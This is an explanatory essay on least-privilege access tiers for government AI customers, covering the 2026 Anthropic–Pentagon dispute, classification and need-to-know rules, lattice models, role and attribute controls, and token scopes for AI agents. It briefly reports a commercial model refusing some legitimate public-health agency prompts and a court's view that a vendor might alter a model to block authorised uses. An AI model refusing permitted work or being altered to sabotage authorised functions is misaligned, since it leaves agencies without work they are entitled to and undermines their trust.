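# Least-privilege access tiers for government AI customers: should vendors grant capabilities agency by agency and mission by mission?

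## What an access tier is and who buys AI inside a government

An access tier is a named set of AI capabilities and conditions that a vendor grants to some customers and withholds from others. The vendor is the company that supplies the model, either directly or through a cloud provider or contractor. Tiers matter for governments because a government contains many customers. Its tax office, police and spy service may all want the same large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. But these agencies do different work and could do different kinds of harm. The vendor can sell them all the same capabilities, or it can give the spy service a capability that the tax office does not get, perhaps for only one kind of mission.

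Whether vendors should grant capabilities agency by agency and mission by mission became a public dispute in the United States in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, had supplied the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) on condition that nobody use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal warfare without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted those conditions removed. The lawsuits that followed revealed much about how agencies obtain commercial AI and who can cut off their access.

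### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest route is a contract between agency and vendor. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded four such contracts, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing office, which deals with software makers on behalf of all federal agencies under a programme called OneGov. The first prices were nominal. *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* (Shadid, 2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT at $1 a year and Google's Gemini at $0.47. Prices that low don't keep any agency out, so an agency that lacks a capability lacks it because someone has withheld it or has not yet authorised it.

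GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try several vendors' models through a chatbot or connect the models to their own software (Whitman, 2025, *AI strategies and compliance plan*). The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, already offered Gemini when it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

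Several parties can cut off access on this route. The vendor can decline to sign, and in its ordinary commercial service it can sometimes intervene against individual requests. The agency can stop using the model, and the central office can end access for all government customers at once. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), all three branches of government lost the service when one purchasing office, GSA, ended its OneGov contract with the company.

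A government cloud region, a set of data centres that a cloud company reserves for public-sector customers, adds another layer of control. The cloud company runs the machines and the accounts, so it can also allow or block access. So can the officials who certify such services as secure enough for government data. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon gave Claude that approval for the most sensitive unclassified work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Without that approval, an agency could have a signed contract and still not be allowed to put its files into the model.

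Often the agency has no contract with the AI vendor. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a contractor whose software many of them already ran. Other firms build Claude into their own products and sell those to the government. In these cases the platform company accepts the vendor's terms, and the vendor may know little about who uses its model. The platform company can also switch to another vendor's model. Under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September 2026 all the Pentagon's work on Palantir's Maven system had moved to other vendors' models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

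Vendors have the least control on classified networks. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national-security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic can do little once the model is in place, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A safeguard in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it cannot stop anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Its usage policy, which lists what customers promise not to do, is "a purely contractual limit". The company told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

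The customer can move its work off a vendor's model, and Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had already moved off Anthropic. The vendor still controls the design of whatever it delivers next. Two of the three judges who heard Anthropic's appeal in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A month earlier, the California court, ruling under a different statute, had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

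People who never use the software can override all of these arrangements. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out that the order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. On 26 March the court barred the agencies from carrying out the order. The September ruling in Washington concerned a separate measure and lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

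### Least privilege

An order that treats the arts endowment and the Pentagon alike is imprecise, and computer security has a more precise approach. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight principles for designing protection into shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Later usage adds a time limit, so that the privilege lapses when the job ends.

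They gave three practical reasons for limiting privileges. It limits the damage a program can do when it goes wrong, reduces the chances for privileged programs to interfere with one another, and leaves investigators fewer places to look if somebody misuses a privilege. Their example from outside computing was the military's need-to-know rule, under which a cleared officer must also have a work reason to see a secret.

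Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that designers should start from no access and justify each permission, instead of starting from full access and listing prohibitions. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions shuts out somebody who should have access and who will complain, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets in somebody who shouldn't have access, and nobody may notice. Something like a mistaken exclusion happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. The district court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

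Least privilege covers more than secrecy, because it also limits what people may do with information they are free to see. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with an airline. A reservation agent may make or cancel a booking for any passenger whose name he can supply, but he may not print the list of everyone on a flight, even though it draws on the same records. A boarding agent may print the list for the flights he handles. The airline restricts the list because it wants a manager of the right rank to review any police request for it.

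The limit reflects what the agent needs, not its character. The airline employs both men and presumably trusts both. Saltzer and Schroeder list accident or error as the first danger, and loyal, careful people have accidents. So a vendor may think highly of a tax office and still see no reason to give it a tool for breaking into computers. An agency with a bad record, meanwhile, may have a real need for a dangerous capability. Distrust is then a reason to supervise the agency more closely or refuse it as a customer, but it is separate from the question of whether the agency needs the capability.

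Taking a privilege back is harder than granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that if a file's owner cancels someone's access in the middle of a task, letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption. The Pentagon faced this problem on a large scale when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a single announcement, declared Anthropic a risk to national security and required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

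With AI, the privilege is a capability, meaning something the model can do and will do for this customer. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" to mean a kind of unforgeable electronic ticket.) A capability is harder to define than access to a file, which is either granted or refused, because the skill a model needs to repair a program overlaps heavily with the skill it needs to find a way to attack one. The 1975 rule is therefore more difficult to apply to a model than to a passenger list, though it is just as sensible an aim.

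### Three meanings of "tier"

Officials and vendors use "tier" or "level" for at least three scales, and a customer can rank high on one and low on another.

Some tiers grade the sensitivity of data. Claude received this kind of approval in June 2025 through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for government. The approval covered FedRAMP's "High" grade and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are the top grades for unclassified information, including unclassified information subject to handling controls. Such a grade determines whether an official may paste a controlled engineering report into the model, but not whether the model may then look for a way to break into the system the report describes.

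Other tiers grade how far an office has got in adopting AI. GSA sorts its own projects this way, according to Whitman. Tier 1 is a general chatbot for every employee. Tier 2 connects models to the agency's programs, for instance to draft procurement documents. Tier 3 embeds AI in existing systems, and includes both software that matches faces for Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, and software that sorts help-desk tickets. GSA gives the face matching extra testing and human review because it is a high-impact use, not because of its tier. The tier number records how deeply the AI is built into existing systems and is a poor guide to how much power it gives anyone.

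Access tiers differ in the capabilities they grant, and Anthropic had at least two before its dispute with the Pentagon. Its standard usage policy forbids customers from exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems or monitoring people without their consent. The policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Claude Gov was also less likely to refuse such work. Both tiers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked within the looser tier for months without treating its restrictions as a security risk, so the later dispute was less about whether to have tiers than about whether the highest tier should have any limits.

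Data classification and capability access sometimes overlap. Claude Gov, for example, will analyse documents marked "Top Secret", a capability that matters only to customers who hold such documents. But clearance for secret data doesn't show that an agency needs every capability, and an agency with no secret data may have a strong case for a powerful one.

### Twelve possible grants

In Velmark, an invented country, four agencies want the same vendor's model. The tax office holds financial records on nearly every adult. The cyber defence agency protects the networks of ministries and hospitals. The foreign-intelligence service spies abroad and may not legally target people inside Velmark. The border police check everyone who enters or leaves.

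The vendor can grant or withhold three capabilities. General assistance means drafting, summarising, translating and everyday programming. Finding software flaws means searching programs for weaknesses an attacker could use. Analysing bulk personal data means combining records on thousands or millions of people to find patterns or pick out individuals. Each cell below shows one possible grant and the use the agency would cite to justify it.

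| Customer | General assistance | Finding software flaws | Analysing bulk personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Answering taxpayers' letters | Checking its own online filing system | Comparing returns with employers' reports to catch fraud |
| Cyber defence agency | Writing security warnings | Finding holes in hospital and ministry networks before attackers do | Searching network logs that identify users |
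| Foreign-intelligence service | Translating foreign documents | Breaking into foreign computers | Sifting intercepted messages |
| Border police | Writing up interviews | Opening travellers' seized phones | Picking out suspects from travel histories |

Each row of the grid shows one agency's access, and agencies with identical rows share a tier. Twelve yes-or-no decisions allow 4,096 different grids. Nobody would seriously defend most of them, but several decisions are hard even in this example. The tax office has a reason to want its filing system checked, but it could ask the cyber defence agency to do it. Under least privilege, that is grounds to refuse the tax office the capability, though it would then have to wait for the check. The tax office, probably the least alarming of the four agencies, also has about the best case for bulk-data access. For the intelligence service, a single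 yes or no on bulk data is too coarse, because the decision covers both messages between foreigners abroad, which it may read, and messages that also involve Velmark's residents, whom it may not target. A border police force could use the same method to pick either a smuggler or a journalist out of travel histories.

Saltzer and Schroeder would have each agency start with no capabilities and justify each one it wants, whereas the Pentagon's demand that vendors permit "all lawful uses" would give it every capability from the start, with the law as the only limit.

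Several parties could help fill in the grid. The vendor knows best how its model fails, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his two conditions on that knowledge. Hegseth objected in February 2026 that a vendor with conditions holds a "veto power" over the armed forces. The agency knows its own work, while a central purchasing office sees all four rows at once. Velmark's parliament could write some of the cells into law.

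Any answer has to show that the limits hold and that whoever set them had the standing to do so. A "no" in the grid might be a refusal the vendor has trained into the model, a filter on a server, or a contract term the vendor has no means of checking. Saltzer and Schroeder listed contracts, along with barbed wire fences, among the outside protections that can reduce what a computer has to enforce itself, but a contract doesn't physically block anyone as a fence does. As for standing, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides what the model may safely do, and in March 2026 the California court called this a public policy question and declined to answer it.

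## Need to know: how governments compartment secrets

Governments were deciding which officials could see which secrets long before they bought AI models, and the United States has published most of its rules for doing so. The basic rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which separates whether a person can be trusted with secrets from whether the person's work requires seeing a particular one.

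### Clearance and need to know

Officials grade a secret by the harm its release would do. It is Confidential if they can reasonably expect an unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. An official in significant doubt between two grades must choose the lower one.

A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is fit to see secrets up to a given classification level. To get access, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, which the order defines as a determination that he or she "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out or assist a lawful government function. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances may therefore have access to entirely different documents.

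In everyday work, the holder of a document decides whether to share it by checking the identity, clearance and need to know of whoever asks. This relies on the judgement of someone who may be busy, junior or a friend of the person asking. For the most sensitive secrets, the government instead keeps a list of who may have access.

### Who admits people to a compartment

A compartment is a category of secret information open only to people whom an authorised official has admitted by name, whatever their clearance. One of the two main families of American compartments is sensitive compartmented information, which belongs to the spy agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates those agencies, and its *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines the term as intelligence that concerns or derives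 from sources, methods or analytical processes and must stay inside formal access systems. A decoded message might qualify because it could reveal which code the Americans had broken. The head of each intelligence agency is responsible for access by its own staff. The director of the CIA decides on access for Congress, the courts and any department that lacks the authority to grant it.

The other family consists of special access programmes. The Pentagon uses them to protect information such as new technology and military capabilities. Only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one, unless the President authorises someone else. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level would not protect it. The White House order requires them to keep the number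 of programmes "at an absolute minimum".

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) describes how a person gains access to one of these programmes. Someone already in the programme nominates the candidate and explains what the candidate needs to know and could contribute. Another official, the access approval authority, decides. The candidate must hold a current clearance, sign a further agreement and accept that they may face a random polygraph test. Anyone given access to a programme also has access to the compartments beneath it, unless the department's central office for these programmes makes an exception.

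The Pentagon has had trouble deciding how narrowly to read "need". An earlier version of the same instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2013), limited access to the fewest people needed to carry out a programme. Under the 2024 version, approvers for Joint Force Integration programmes also consider whether a candidate could help related but separate programmes work together. Approvers for Strategic Enabler programmes must ignore this factor.

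The compartments themselves also need review, since the people inside have little reason to close one. The agency head or principal deputy must review every special access programme once a year and decide whether it still meets the order's requirements. Pentagon planners must also write down the criteria for ending a programme. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, may inspect programmes, but an agency head can limit this right to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programmes. Before the Pentagon creates a new top-level programme, it must notify the defence committees of Congress in writing and wait 30 days.

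Under originator control, an agency that shares a document it produced can mark it so that recipients must ask before passing it on. For documents from before the 2009 order took effect, recipients generally need that consent even if the document is unmarked. They may pass newer documents to another American agency without asking, unless the originator has marked them otherwise, provided the people there meet the usual conditions for access. ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive on markings, tells intelligence staff to choose the least restrictive controls appropriate to the information.

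If there is an imminent threat to life, the head of an intelligence agency may authorise disclosure to people who would not otherwise be eligible. ODNI allows this when there is too little time for the normal channels, generally less than 12 hours. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and must tell the originator within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits.

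### Labels and the lattice

In the 1970s computer scientists turned levels and compartments into mathematics, so that a shared military computer could apply the rules itself. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives the standard account. Every person, program and file gets a label (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of compartments. The levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Then:

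(L1, C1) dominates (L2, C2) exactly when L1 ≥ L2 and C2 ⊆ C1.

In words, the first label must be at least as high as the second and must include every compartment in it.

Suppose Velmark, the invented country from the previous section, has five compartments: satellites, ciphers, agents, missiles and submarines. An analyst holds the label (Top Secret, {satellites, ciphers}). She asks for a report at (Secret, {satellites}). Top Secret is higher than Secret and her set contains satellites, so the computer lets her read it. Then she asks for a report at (Confidential, {satellites, agents}). Her level is two steps higher than the report requires, but the computer denies her access because her set does not contain agents, and no clearance level makes up for a missing compartment.

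Four levels and five compartments allow 4 × 2⁵ = 4 × 32 = 128 labels. The analyst can read files at any of the four levels whose compartments all come from her two, which makes 4 × 2² = 16 labels out of the 128. Each new compartment doubles the total, but organisations use few of the combinations. Sandhu describes one scheme, based on common military practice, with four levels and eight compartments. It used 21 of its 1,024 possible labels. (Sandhu calls the single elements "categories" and keeps "compartments" for sets of them.)

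Some pairs of labels have no order. A person with (Secret, {agents}) and a person with (Top Secret, {satellites}) can each read files that the other cannot, so neither label dominates. But any two labels have a join, the lowest label that dominates both, which has the higher of the two levels and all the compartments of either. A memo that draws on files with these two labels therefore belongs at (Top Secret, {agents, satellites}). An ordered set is called a lattice if every pair of elements has a join and also a highest element that both dominate.

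Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the best-known model of this kind. As Sandhu formulates it, the model has two compulsory rules:

- A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

The usual shorthand is "no read up, no write down". The write rule guards against software that has been tampered with. Suppose the analyst edits a secret report in a text editor that a spy has altered to copy the report into a file anybody can open. The read rule doesn't prevent this leak, because she is allowed to read the report. The write rule does, because an editor running at Secret can't write to an Unclassified file.

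Sandhu stresses that the write rule applies to programs, not people. A government trusts a cleared person not to put secrets in an unclassified letter, but it has no grounds to trust a program that way. The person must still log in at the lower level before writing the letter.

The model controls only flows between labels, so it does not prevent a leak between two people with the same label. A program can also signal through side effects, such as using up memory in a pattern that a program at a lower level can detect. Sandhu put the possible rate at several million bits per second where nobody has tried to prevent it. The labels must also stay fixed, because a computer that marked every file Unclassified just before opening it would obey the read rule without protecting anything. McLean (1987) criticized the theorem that supporters cited as a reason for confidence in such systems, because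 the theorem also holds for systems that contradict Bell and LaPadula's own idea of security.

### Too little sharing and too much access

In January 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The NSA had not distributed the information, and although another agency could have had it by asking, none did. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the President set up to investigate the attacks, found other cases in which an agency distributed a report only through a compartmented channel, or was asked for information but could not share it.

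The Commission's 2004 report blamed the need-to-know rule itself. Requiring proof of need before sharing works only if someone can tell in advance who will need the information. The people who could have connected two reports often did not know the second one existed. Officials also had an incentive to withhold information, because they risked punishment only for sharing too much. The Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, said that half the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be classified, according to Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004).

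The Commission already knew what attack had happened, which made it easier to see who should have had each report. Compartments were also only part of the problem. Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Justice Department memoranda from 1995 for the "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. The Commission's staff called that an oversimplification in a study that stayed secret for five years (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). Even so, the point about prediction applies to any scheme that fixes access in advance.

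Agencies shared more information after 2001, and then suffered large leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables that she could reach through a network the military shared with diplomats. Defense Daily reported that an executive order the following year required agencies to appoint a senior official for classified information and sharing, and to start programmes for detecting insider threats. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the NSA, took a huge number of its files and gave some to journalists. The House intelligence committee later found that he had abused his administrator's access to search colleagues' personal drives.

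Jack Teixeira had a similar job. He maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Air National Guard and shared secrets on the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force's inspector general found staff had confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. The inspector general wrote that computer specialists "require system access to perform system maintenance", but not access to the intelligence itself. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel.

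Excess access only partly explains the leak. According to *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023), the main contributing factors were the unit's poor security culture and its members' deliberate failure to report their concerns. Task & Purpose reported that the inspector general listed inconsistent definitions of need to know among the indirect factors. People who had noticed something wrong could have stopped Teixeira even with his permissions unchanged, though narrower permissions would have reduced what he could take.

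The 9/11 Commission had already proposed a way for agencies to share more secrets without opening everything to everyone. It wanted analysts to be able to search across agencies, with controls on each piece of data instead of the whole network, and a record of who had looked at what. Teixeira's unit, by contrast, treated a login to the network as permission to browse.

### Compartments for capabilities

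A compartment restricts access to information that already exists, while an AI tier restricts the ability to produce new information. The officials who manage a compartment can in principle list every document in it and every person on the access list, but nobody can list in advance what a customer will produce with a model. If Velmark's cyber defence agency gets a model that finds software flaws, and the model finds a previously unknown one in a hospital's records system, the agency then has a new secret.

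The contrast is only partial, because the Pentagon compartments capabilities as well as documents. Its rules distinguish between knowing about a protected capability and having authority to use it. Military commanders get that authority through a process called apportionment, which allows them to plan with the capability, settles who may deploy and employ it, and confirms that it complies with domestic and international law. A vendor could similarly tell every agency what a model can do and how to apply for those capabilities, but switch them on for only some agencies. That would remove at least one cause of the failures before 2001, which was that people did not ask for things they had never heard of.

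Revoking access also limits an agency more when the access is to an AI model rather than to a secret. Someone who leaves a compartment still remembers what he read there, while an agency that loses a flaw-finding model keeps the flaws it has already found but can't use the model to find more. Short grants are therefore more useful for AI than for documents, and a yearly review like the one special access programmes undergo could end with the agency losing the capability.

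The lattice also shows why the word "tier" is slightly misleading, because a tier suggests a ladder with the most trusted customer at the top. If Velmark gives its tax office bulk-data analysis and its cyber defence agency flaw-finding, neither agency ranks above the other, just as two people in different compartments don't have to differ in rank. A vendor that offered only a ladder would have to give one of the agencies a capability it didn't need. The military scheme with 21 labels in use suggests that a vendor could avoid this problem without offering every combination of capabilities.

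A more serious difference is that a government restricts access to its own secrets, while an AI vendor restricts access to its product. Under the White House order, need to know is a determination "within the executive branch", and a vendor is outside that branch. The vendor usually has nobody working on the agency's mission who can nominate users, and the agency may not be allowed to tell it what the mission is. The closest parallel is originator control, which gives the producer of a document a say in who else receives it. But a vendor and an agency have no common superior, whereas the originating agency and the recipient both answer to the President. ODNI also has an official who handles disputes over sharing intelligence with American recipients.

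The President can also open the government's compartments. Some lawyers read a Supreme Court opinion as giving him complete authority over classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). In the summer of 2026, President Trump said that one official, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official warned that this could expose cyber exploits and get people killed, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (2026). Compartments protect secrets from the subordinates of whoever controls them, but much less from that person's superiors. The President can't remove a limit that a vendor builds into its product just by saying so, although he can stop buying the product.

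The 9/11 Commission also described officials who had nothing to gain by sharing, whereas a vendor earns money when it grants access. The vendor will therefore probably lean towards granting it, except where it fears a scandal. So AI tiers won't necessarily go wrong mainly by being too tight, as compartments did before 2001.

The inspector general's finding about Teixeira applies almost unchanged to AI models. The technicians who install a model on an agency's network need access to the machines, but they do not need to read the agency's questions or use the model's most dangerous capabilities. The Pentagon's admission procedure also applies, with some adjustment. A unit in Velmark's cyber defence agency could describe its task, an official outside the unit could approve the request, and the grant could lapse after a year unless renewed. The vendor could require all of these steps without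 learning which hospital the unit was testing.

### Labelling what a model writes

Under existing government rules, anyone who summarises, paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document must carry its markings forward, list the sources and apply the longest period of secrecy among them. Officials call this derivative classification. An official who asks a model to summarise three secret reports is also doing derivative classification.

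Deciding which sources count is harder. A human author can usually tell which reports went into a memo. For software, Sandhu advises assuming that anything a program has read may end up in anything it writes. The same assumption should apply to a language model, because its user can't see which documents shaped an answer. Each answer should therefore start with the join of the labels on everything the model could read during the session, including documents it didn't quote. By the same reasoning, if an agency trains a model further on compartmented reports, the altered model and what it later writes should carry the label of those reports.

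Applied carelessly, the rule would make most of the output useless. If Velmark's model is given files from all five compartments, every answer will be labelled (Top Secret, {satellites, ciphers, agents, missiles, submarines}), and hardly anybody may read it. Under least privilege, a session starts with only the files its task requires, so its answers have lower labels. A trained person can then move the harmless parts into a separate document. The White House order similarly says that, where practicable, staff should put a small classified portion in an addendum or prepare a version at the lowest level they can. The 9/11 Commission also wanted reports to separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them. Sandhu treats moving information downwards in this way as an exception to the lattice, so somebody has to take responsibility for it.

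The join can also be too low. If the cyber defence agency's model reads only public program code, the join of its sources is Unclassified, even if its answer contains a working method for breaking into the computer systems of every hospital in the country. American rules cover part of this problem by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. Officials may also classify vulnerabilities in systems that bear on national security. The join is therefore a minimum, and somebody must also check what is new in the answer. The model's access tier cannot replace that check, because a restricted model can also produce something harmless, such as a translation of a newspaper.

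When employees or contractors without the authority to classify produce something they believe should be secret, they must protect it and promptly send it to an agency that has that authority. The agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This works for a person who happens to find one flaw, but a unit that runs a flaw-finding model every night could submit a month of discoveries before it receives its first decision.

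## Roles, attributes and scopes: how cloud systems and software agents are limited

No official could approve by hand every request that a flaw-finding unit sends in a night. Cloud companies face the same problem on a larger scale, and their software uses prewritten rules to decide each request almost instantly. Most of those rules rest on two ideas about what makes a person eligible, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, helped to define both.

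### Roles and attributes

Many early shared computers let the owner of a file decide who else could open it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued that many companies and civilian agencies should not rely mainly on this method. A tax clerk, for example, doesn't own the taxpayers' files she works on. In role-based access control, the organisation attaches permissions to jobs, called roles, and assigns people to them, so a person can do whatever her roles permit and nothing else.

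Suppose 200 analysts all need the same 30 permissions. Without roles, an administrator has to maintain 200 × 30 = 6,000 entries. With one role, there are only 200 + 30 = 230, and the administrator can remove all 30 permissions from an analyst who changes teams by deleting one entry. NIST's *Role Based Access Control* attributes the method's dominance to this saving. Agreement on the details came more slowly than adoption. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) complained in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* that no authoritative definition existed, and an American national standard followed only in 2004.

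A role records someone's job but not what she is working on today. Velmark's cyber defence agency might want its analysts to scan a hospital's software only if the hospital has asked for help, and only while that request is open. With roles alone, an administrator would need a separate role for each hospital and would have to keep adding and removing people. Attribute-based access control instead checks attributes of the person, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014). One rule can then cover every hospital by allowing a scan if the analyst belongs to the hospital team, the hospital has consented and its request has not expired.

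The drawback is that somebody must keep the attributes correct. If a hospital withdraws its consent and nobody updates the record, the system will keep allowing scans. Clearances and compartments are also attributes, so the lattice that military computers used is an example of such a policy.

### One request, step by step

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), documents the steps its software follows to decide whether to allow a request. By default, the software refuses every request except those from the account's root user, a master login with full access. Any other request succeeds only if a policy allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. An organisation can also set a policy that grants no permissions itself but limits what other policies can grant.

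Suppose the Velmark agency runs its flaw-finding model in a cloud of this kind. An analyst in the hospital team asks the model to scan a test copy of the program that North Hospital uses for patient records. The software makes these checks:

1. **Explicit denials.** The agency forbids scans of live hospital systems. The target is a test copy, so the denial doesn't apply.
2. **The organisation's caps.** Velmark's digital ministry, which sets the caps for every agency, lets this one scan program code.
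3. **The target's own policy.** The test copy has none, so the decision depends on the analyst's permissions.
4. **The role.** The hospital team's role allows both scanning test copies and deleting them.
5. **The role's boundary.** An administrator has capped the role so that it can scan but not delete.
6. **The session.** This morning the analyst received temporary credentials for North Hospital only. The request matches them, and the scan starts.

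If she had aimed at the live system, the first check would have ended the matter. A request to delete the test copy gets past the role but fails at the boundary, and a scan of South Hospital's copy fails only at the last check. Leaving aside policies on the target itself, the permitted actions are:

(role ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation's caps) − explicit denials

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* likewise describes a user's resulting permissions as an intersection of the user's own policies and the organisation's.

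On AWS, if the target's own policy names a particular login session, it can allow that session to take an action that the role's boundary doesn't mention. An explicit denial would still block the action, so leaving a dangerous action off a boundary is a weaker limit than forbidding it. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list permissions instead of prohibitions is a sound starting point, but a system with several overlapping policies needs prohibitions as well.

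An AI vendor could copy this arrangement. The vendor's access tier would set the outer limit, a central office could narrow it, and each agency would assign roles within what remained. If the tax office's tier excluded flaw-finding, no administrator there could grant it to a colleague. The vendor also wouldn't need to know the names of agency staff.

### What FedRAMP and impact levels certify

Government buyers often ask first about cloud security authorization, which is a different kind of approval. FedRAMP grades cloud services Low, Moderate or High according to whether a breach or failure would do limited, serious or severe harm. The Defense Department's scale runs from Impact Level 2, for public and other low-risk information, to Level 6, for information up to Secret. Claude received approval at Levels 4 and 5.

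Assessors check things like encryption, logging and the provider's staff, not what a model running in the service may do. Velmark's tax office and its cyber defence agency could therefore rent space in the same certified data centre and have access to entirely different model capabilities. A dangerous capability also does not always require a high certification grade. An agency that looks for flaws in publicly available software handles no secret data at the start, so a low grade might be enough until the model finds a flaw.

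### Temporary access and review

Temporary permissions are safer than permanent ones because an intruder who steals an account gets whatever permissions it holds at that moment. On Unix computers, the sudo command has long let a user borrow an administrator's powers for one task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends a similar permission model for AI agents. In the cloud version, called just-in-time access, an analyst requests an extra role, a colleague or an automatic rule approves it, and the role expires after perhaps two hours.

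If a hospital's computers fail at three in the morning, the colleague who approves access may be asleep. Organisations keep "break-glass" accounts for such cases. These work without prior approval, but using one sets off an alert, and somebody must justify the use afterwards. The intelligence agencies' emergency rule for secrets is similar, requiring a report to the originator within 24 hours. Both arrangements work only while emergencies are rare, because an emergency account that staff use every week has become an ordinary permission with less supervision than the others.

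In periodic reviews, managers are supposed to check who holds which permissions and remove any that are no longer needed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about AI agents, describes broad roles and "entitlements creep", the build-up of permissions over time, as continuing problems. It adds that just-in-time access is still not used everywhere.

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested that the intelligence agencies measure access in risk tokens. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and staff who ran out would ask a manager. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) revives the idea for software, which can easily do the arithmetic.

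### Tokens and scopes for AI agents

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can send requests like the analyst's without her involvement. It usually carries a different kind of token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a user can delegate part of her access to a program without giving it her password. The token lists its scopes, which are the actions the holder may take and the data it may use.

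Many people skip this and give the agent their own login. NIST objects that the organisation then can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. The common kind of token works for anyone who gets hold of it, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September 2026.

Scopes also tend to be much wider than the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a bank customer who wants an agent to make one payment. The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and the customer must agree or give up. Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent working on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools. An older type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

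The remedy is an intersection again:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's scopes ∩ what the task needs

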